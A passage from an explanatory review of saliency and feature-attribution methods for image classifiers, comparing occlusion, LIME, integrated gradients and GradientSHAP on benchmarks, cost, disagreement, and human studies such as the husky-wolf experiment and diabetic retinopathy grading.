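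Low scores like these could mean that the maps are inaccurate or that the networks use the background. The maps seem to be at least part of the problem, because Grad-CAM reached 0.46 on a network for which integrated gradients reached 0.36. But Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and one smooth blob over an animal scores better than speckle even if both reflect the network equally well. Overlap tests are also uninformative when the object fills the frame, because every map then gets a perfect score.

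Another version replaces the outline with a record of where people looked. Stefani and colleagues compared maps with eye-tracking data for birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions. They tested Grad-CAM and similar methods, but none of the four covered here. They also used different explanation methods for different kinds of network, so a difference in the results could come from the method or the network. For one kind of network, the maps covered almost the same area as the gaze data but had almost no linear correlation with it, so the choice of measure could reverse the conclusion. A more basic problem is that gaze data shows what people found worth looking at, which may not be what the network used.

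### Planted evidence

We know more about what the right attribution is if we build the images ourselves. Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark (2019) consists of photographs of scenes with cut-out objects, such as dogs, pasted into them. One network learns to name the object, and another learns to name the scene from the same pictures. The dog should get more attribution from the first network than from the second, and a method that highlights it equally for both is probably responding to the picture rather than to the network.

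FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds whose species differ only in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. Some training images have parts missing, so an image with a wing removed resembles those the network was trained on. One test checks whether a part's attribution matches the drop in score when that part is removed.

These benchmarks come closest to providing known correct answers, but they have biases too. Researchers who plant evidence in an image control which cues are available, but the network may still learn to use the cut edges of a pasted dog instead of the dog. The FunnyBirds test just described is itself occlusion with an unusually clean fill, so it favours occlusion and also misses redundant evidence. A method that does well on generated birds may also not do well on photographs, which contain more evidence, and messier evidence.

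### How much do the methods disagree?

The choice of method matters more because different methods can give different maps. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations, and 21 said they had often run into it. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Hardly anyone compared the values, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

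They built six measures from these answers and applied them to a ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, they used the dataset's object outlines as superpixels.

| Measure | What it compares | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | The same, with matching positions | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | The same, with matching signs | 0.92 |
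| Signed rank agreement | The same, with matching positions and signs | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all the regions | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.93 |

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

Both results need careful interpretation. Object outlines usually divide a photograph into only a few regions, so maps can easily agree by chance. With three regions, two random lists of the top two would share two thirds of their entries on average. Pixel correlations, on the other hand, can miss agreement about regions. If one map gives four neighbouring pixels the values 2, 0, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2, 0 and 2, the maps disagree about every pixel but give the region the same total. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement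 depends on how finely the image is divided. They didn't compare LIME with integrated gradients on photographs, because LIME scores superpixels and integrated gradients scores pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui's comparison by superpixel, described earlier, found only partial agreement on large networks.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two maps conflict, asking which is correct is usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which axioms we prefer. This is true of occlusion and integrated gradients on the three-region classifier. But it doesn't justify a map that changes because LIME drew too few masks, or because a grey square looked like part of a jigsaw puzzle.

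Practitioners have little guidance when explanation methods disagree. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work how they resolved them. Half used their own rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, about a third had no method, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

### What each method costs

No method is clearly the most accurate, so people often choose one based on computing time and their access to the model. Klotz and colleagues measured an average of 28.6 seconds for a LIME map and 2.0 seconds for an occlusion map, on images only 120 pixels wide. Those times depend heavily on the number of masks and windows. A gradient takes perhaps two or three times as long as a forward pass, so integrated gradients with 50 steps is several times faster than LIME with 1,000 masks. GradientSHAP can be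 even faster, but its maps are then noisier.

The last two columns of the table combine the results above with what follows from how each method works.

| Method | Access needed | Calls for one 224-pixel image | Resolution | Tests that favour it | Tests that penalize it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Scores | 626 forward passes (32-pixel patch, stride 8) | Patch, blurred by overlap | Removal of similar patches with the same fill | Removal tests where evidence is redundant; overlap with small objects |
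| LIME | Scores | 1,000 forward passes by default | Superpixel | Removal of the same superpixels with the same fill | Repeated runs; slight noise in the image |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | Pixel | Deletion with a fill that matches the baseline | ROAR and other tests that reward smooth maps; overlap with objects of the baseline's colour |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | 5 gradients by default in Captum, 200 in SHAP | Pixel | Deletion with a fill that resembles its baselines | Tests that reward smooth maps; repeated runs with few draws |

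## Do the maps help people judge a classifier?

People usually draw these maps to help someone decide whether to trust a model or one of its predictions. The tests in the previous section compare maps with the classifier's behaviour or with outlines of the object, so they don't involve such decisions. Several experiments have asked people to make decisions of this kind with and without maps.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

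The best-known experiment comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, and trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

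The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, all correct except those for a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

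| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students who suspected snow at the start had other theories too. After the explanations, the students were much more certain about it.

These changes are large, but the experiment had no control group. The same students answered twice, so some may have changed their minds because they saw the photographs again, or because being asked again suggested that something was wrong. The experiment also had no good classifier, so it couldn't distinguish students who had learned to spot a bad model from those who had become suspicious of every model. And the flaw was planted, easy to see and present in the photographs on display, so the result is little evidence of whether the maps help people find flaws that nobody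 has thought of.

In a separate experiment with text, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between a flawed classifier and a cleaned-up version. People were good at picking the better one, and general suspicion of classifiers wouldn't have helped them choose. But again every group saw explanations, so the experiment didn't test how well people choose without them.

### The same task with control groups

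In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the husky task and added the missing comparisons. They recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments, and about 240 in each passed the screening. They tested whether people could predict the classifier's answers instead of asking about trust.

In each of three rounds, people studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its answers on seven new ones. Some people saw attribution maps with the photographs they studied, and others saw no maps. A control group saw maps computed from the photograph alone. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so the maps could help only if people learned something from them that applied to new photographs.

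The study included two of the four methods covered here, occlusion and integrated gradients. The table gives the percentage of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. Guessing would score 50%.

| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
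| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The husky result held up in the stricter design. Occlusion maps improved people's predictions by 13 points, while maps unrelated to the classifier didn't help, so the gain doesn't come just from having something extra to look at. With occlusion, the improvement was statistically significant on the huskies but not on the leaves, and with integrated gradients it was the reverse. The study had about 30 people per condition, too few to show which of the two methods is more useful, and it didn't test LIME.

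No map helped with the ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the classifier may be responding to the ear's shape, its colour or its size relative to the head. With huskies and wolves, the location is nearly enough to explain the classifier's decision, because anyone can see that the highlighted area is snow. Colin and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports their explanation, although three tasks are a small basis for a general rule.

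In the same study, methods that scored better on a deletion test were no more useful to people, and if anything were slightly less useful.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Developers who inspect a classifier usually don't know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible cues.

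The attribution maps came from SmoothGrad, so people did not see any of the four methods. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Normal classifier, no warning | Classifier with cue, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Classifier with cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Predictions and SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, because a median of 3 isn't a rejection. That seems right for anyone who needs a clear verdict, but the maps had some value. Among people who received no warning, those who saw only predictions rated both kinds of classifier 4, while those with maps rated the defective kind a point lower. The only group to reject the defective kind, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method called TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept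 that the user names. Users of such a method must therefore already suspect a particular concept before they can test it.

The paper also reports a computational test of integrated gradients, without participants. In one task, a network estimated children's developmental stage from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to the training images of one age group. To confirm that the network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto other images and counted how often the prediction switched to that group. They then used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, to compare the integrated gradients maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

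| Classifier | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

For the dogs, the map highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored the tag as when the classifier used it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the classifier depended on it. This may be partly due to the black baseline, because a light tag differs more from black than its darker surroundings do.

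Other planted cues are even harder to detect, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed a blurred background. A viewer would see highlights on the background but couldn't tell that the blur caused them.

A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to explain the class tied to that cue. This is good advice for checking a suspicion, but someone who has never thought of the tag has no reason to choose those images. The students in the husky experiment didn't face this problem, because the researchers had chosen the photographs for them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare explanation methods on that task.

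### Accepting or rejecting one prediction

Many users have to decide whether to believe a single label, rather than assess a whole classifier. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people without special expertise judged whether a network's labels were correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, a map from an object detector that had no access to the network, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

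The study tested none of the four methods. Nguyen and colleagues tried integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They also cite an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which integrated gradients maps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces.

About two thirds of the labels in the main test were wrong, partly because the researchers had altered some photographs to fool the network. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

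| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object detector's map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The maps made no significant difference to people's accuracy on ImageNet. On the dog breeds, both extremal perturbation and the similar photographs made people significantly less accurate. In a smaller test, 11 machine-learning researchers judged ImageNet labels. Those shown similar photographs were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those shown Grad-CAM maps.

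The maps look better on unaltered ImageNet photographs when the results are weighted to match how often the network is right in practice. People were then right 84.8% of the time without a map and up to 88.8% with one. Nguyen and colleagues observed that people accept more of a network's labels when an explanation comes with them, which may explain the difference between the two results.

Suppose people accept 70% of a classifier's correct labels and 40% of its wrong ones, and adding a map raises both figures by 10 points. The map has led people to accept more labels without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

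| Share of labels that are correct | People's accuracy without the map | People's accuracy with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 62% | 56% |

If an uninformative map makes people more likely to accept the classifier's labels, it can appear to help when the classifier is usually right, even though it makes people miss more of its mistakes. Overall accuracy can't distinguish this effect from better judgement, so a study needs to report separately how often people accept correct labels and how often they accept wrong ones.

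This can't explain all of the improvement on ImageNet. People who saw the object detector's map rejected more labels than the others, and they also did well on the unaltered photographs. But that map contained no information about the network, so their success isn't evidence that people need to know which pixels the network used.

On the altered dog photographs, people shown any kind of explanation were more likely to agree with the wrong label than people shown none. The maps typically highlighted a large part of the dog's body, which is consistent with almost any breed. Such a map doesn't help someone who can't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter see that the label is wrong.

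### Doctors grading photographs of the retina

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested integrated gradients with ten ophthalmologists. Five were general ophthalmologists, and the rest were specialists or trainees in retinal disease. They graded 1,796 photographs from diabetic patients for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The doctors worked without help, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, or with the chart and an integrated gradients map.

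| Help | Patients with moderate or worse disease whom doctors identified | Other patients whom doctors correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The predicted grades alone account for 8.1 of the 9.3 points gained between the first and last rows in the first column. Adding the map raised the first column by another 1.2 points and lowered the second by 0.6, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Sayres and colleagues conclude that, for most cases, the map and grades together were only as effective as the grades alone.

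The average also doesn't show that grades with maps made doctors more accurate on patients who had the disease (p < 0.001) but less accurate on patients who didn't (p = 0.006). One possible reason is that maps are usually rescaled, which can make a healthy eye's map look as intense as a diseased eye's and lead a doctor to mistake a highlight for a lesion.

Both kinds of help made the doctors more confident but slower. The doctors sped up with practice, most of all when they had maps. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that, with help, general ophthalmologists matched the network's accuracy and retina specialists began to exceed it.

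The chart of the network's scores for each grade can itself prompt a doctor to look again. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, describe an eye with moderate disease that two of three unaided doctors marked as healthy. The network also rated "no disease" most likely, but it gave some weight to "moderate". All three doctors who saw these scores without a map gave the correct grade.

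Later work has tried to keep the benefits and avoid the harm. The screening system in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* uses integrated gradients maps only when the network predicts disease, and turns them into circles around the highlighted spots. Doctors therefore see no misleading circles for healthy patients the network classifies correctly, but when it wrongly predicts disease, they still see circles that seem to mark lesions.

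Another option is to build the map into the classifier. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*, a network computes a map of the evidence for disease and bases its prediction on that map. Highlighting the regions with the most evidence made grading significantly faster and improved accuracy on difficult borderline cases. Those maps are part of the model's calculation, so the result doesn't apply to integrated gradients.

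### When a sensible map accompanies a wrong answer

Counts in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* suggest that checking whether the map falls on real lesions is a weak way for doctors to catch the network's mistakes. Among photographs of grade 2 disease, integrated gradients maps touched hard exudates, a common kind of lesion, in 228 of the 238 that the network graded correctly (96%) and in 156 of the 177 that it got wrong (88%). A network can respond to genuine lesions and still misjudge how severe the disease is.

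Highlights in the expected place also encourage confirmation bias. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that when a map marks the object, people conclude that the network uses the object as they would, although it may rely on different features. Highlights in an unexpected place are easier to learn from if the viewer can recognize what they mark, as with the snow in the husky experiment.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* distinguishes whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction from whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. A map can pass both checks even when the diagnosis is wrong. The review also cites a panel of 37 experts on AI tools for cancer that considered performance and generalizability essential but explainability only recommended, reasoning that a tool proven in clinical trials can be worth using even if nobody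 can explain each prediction.
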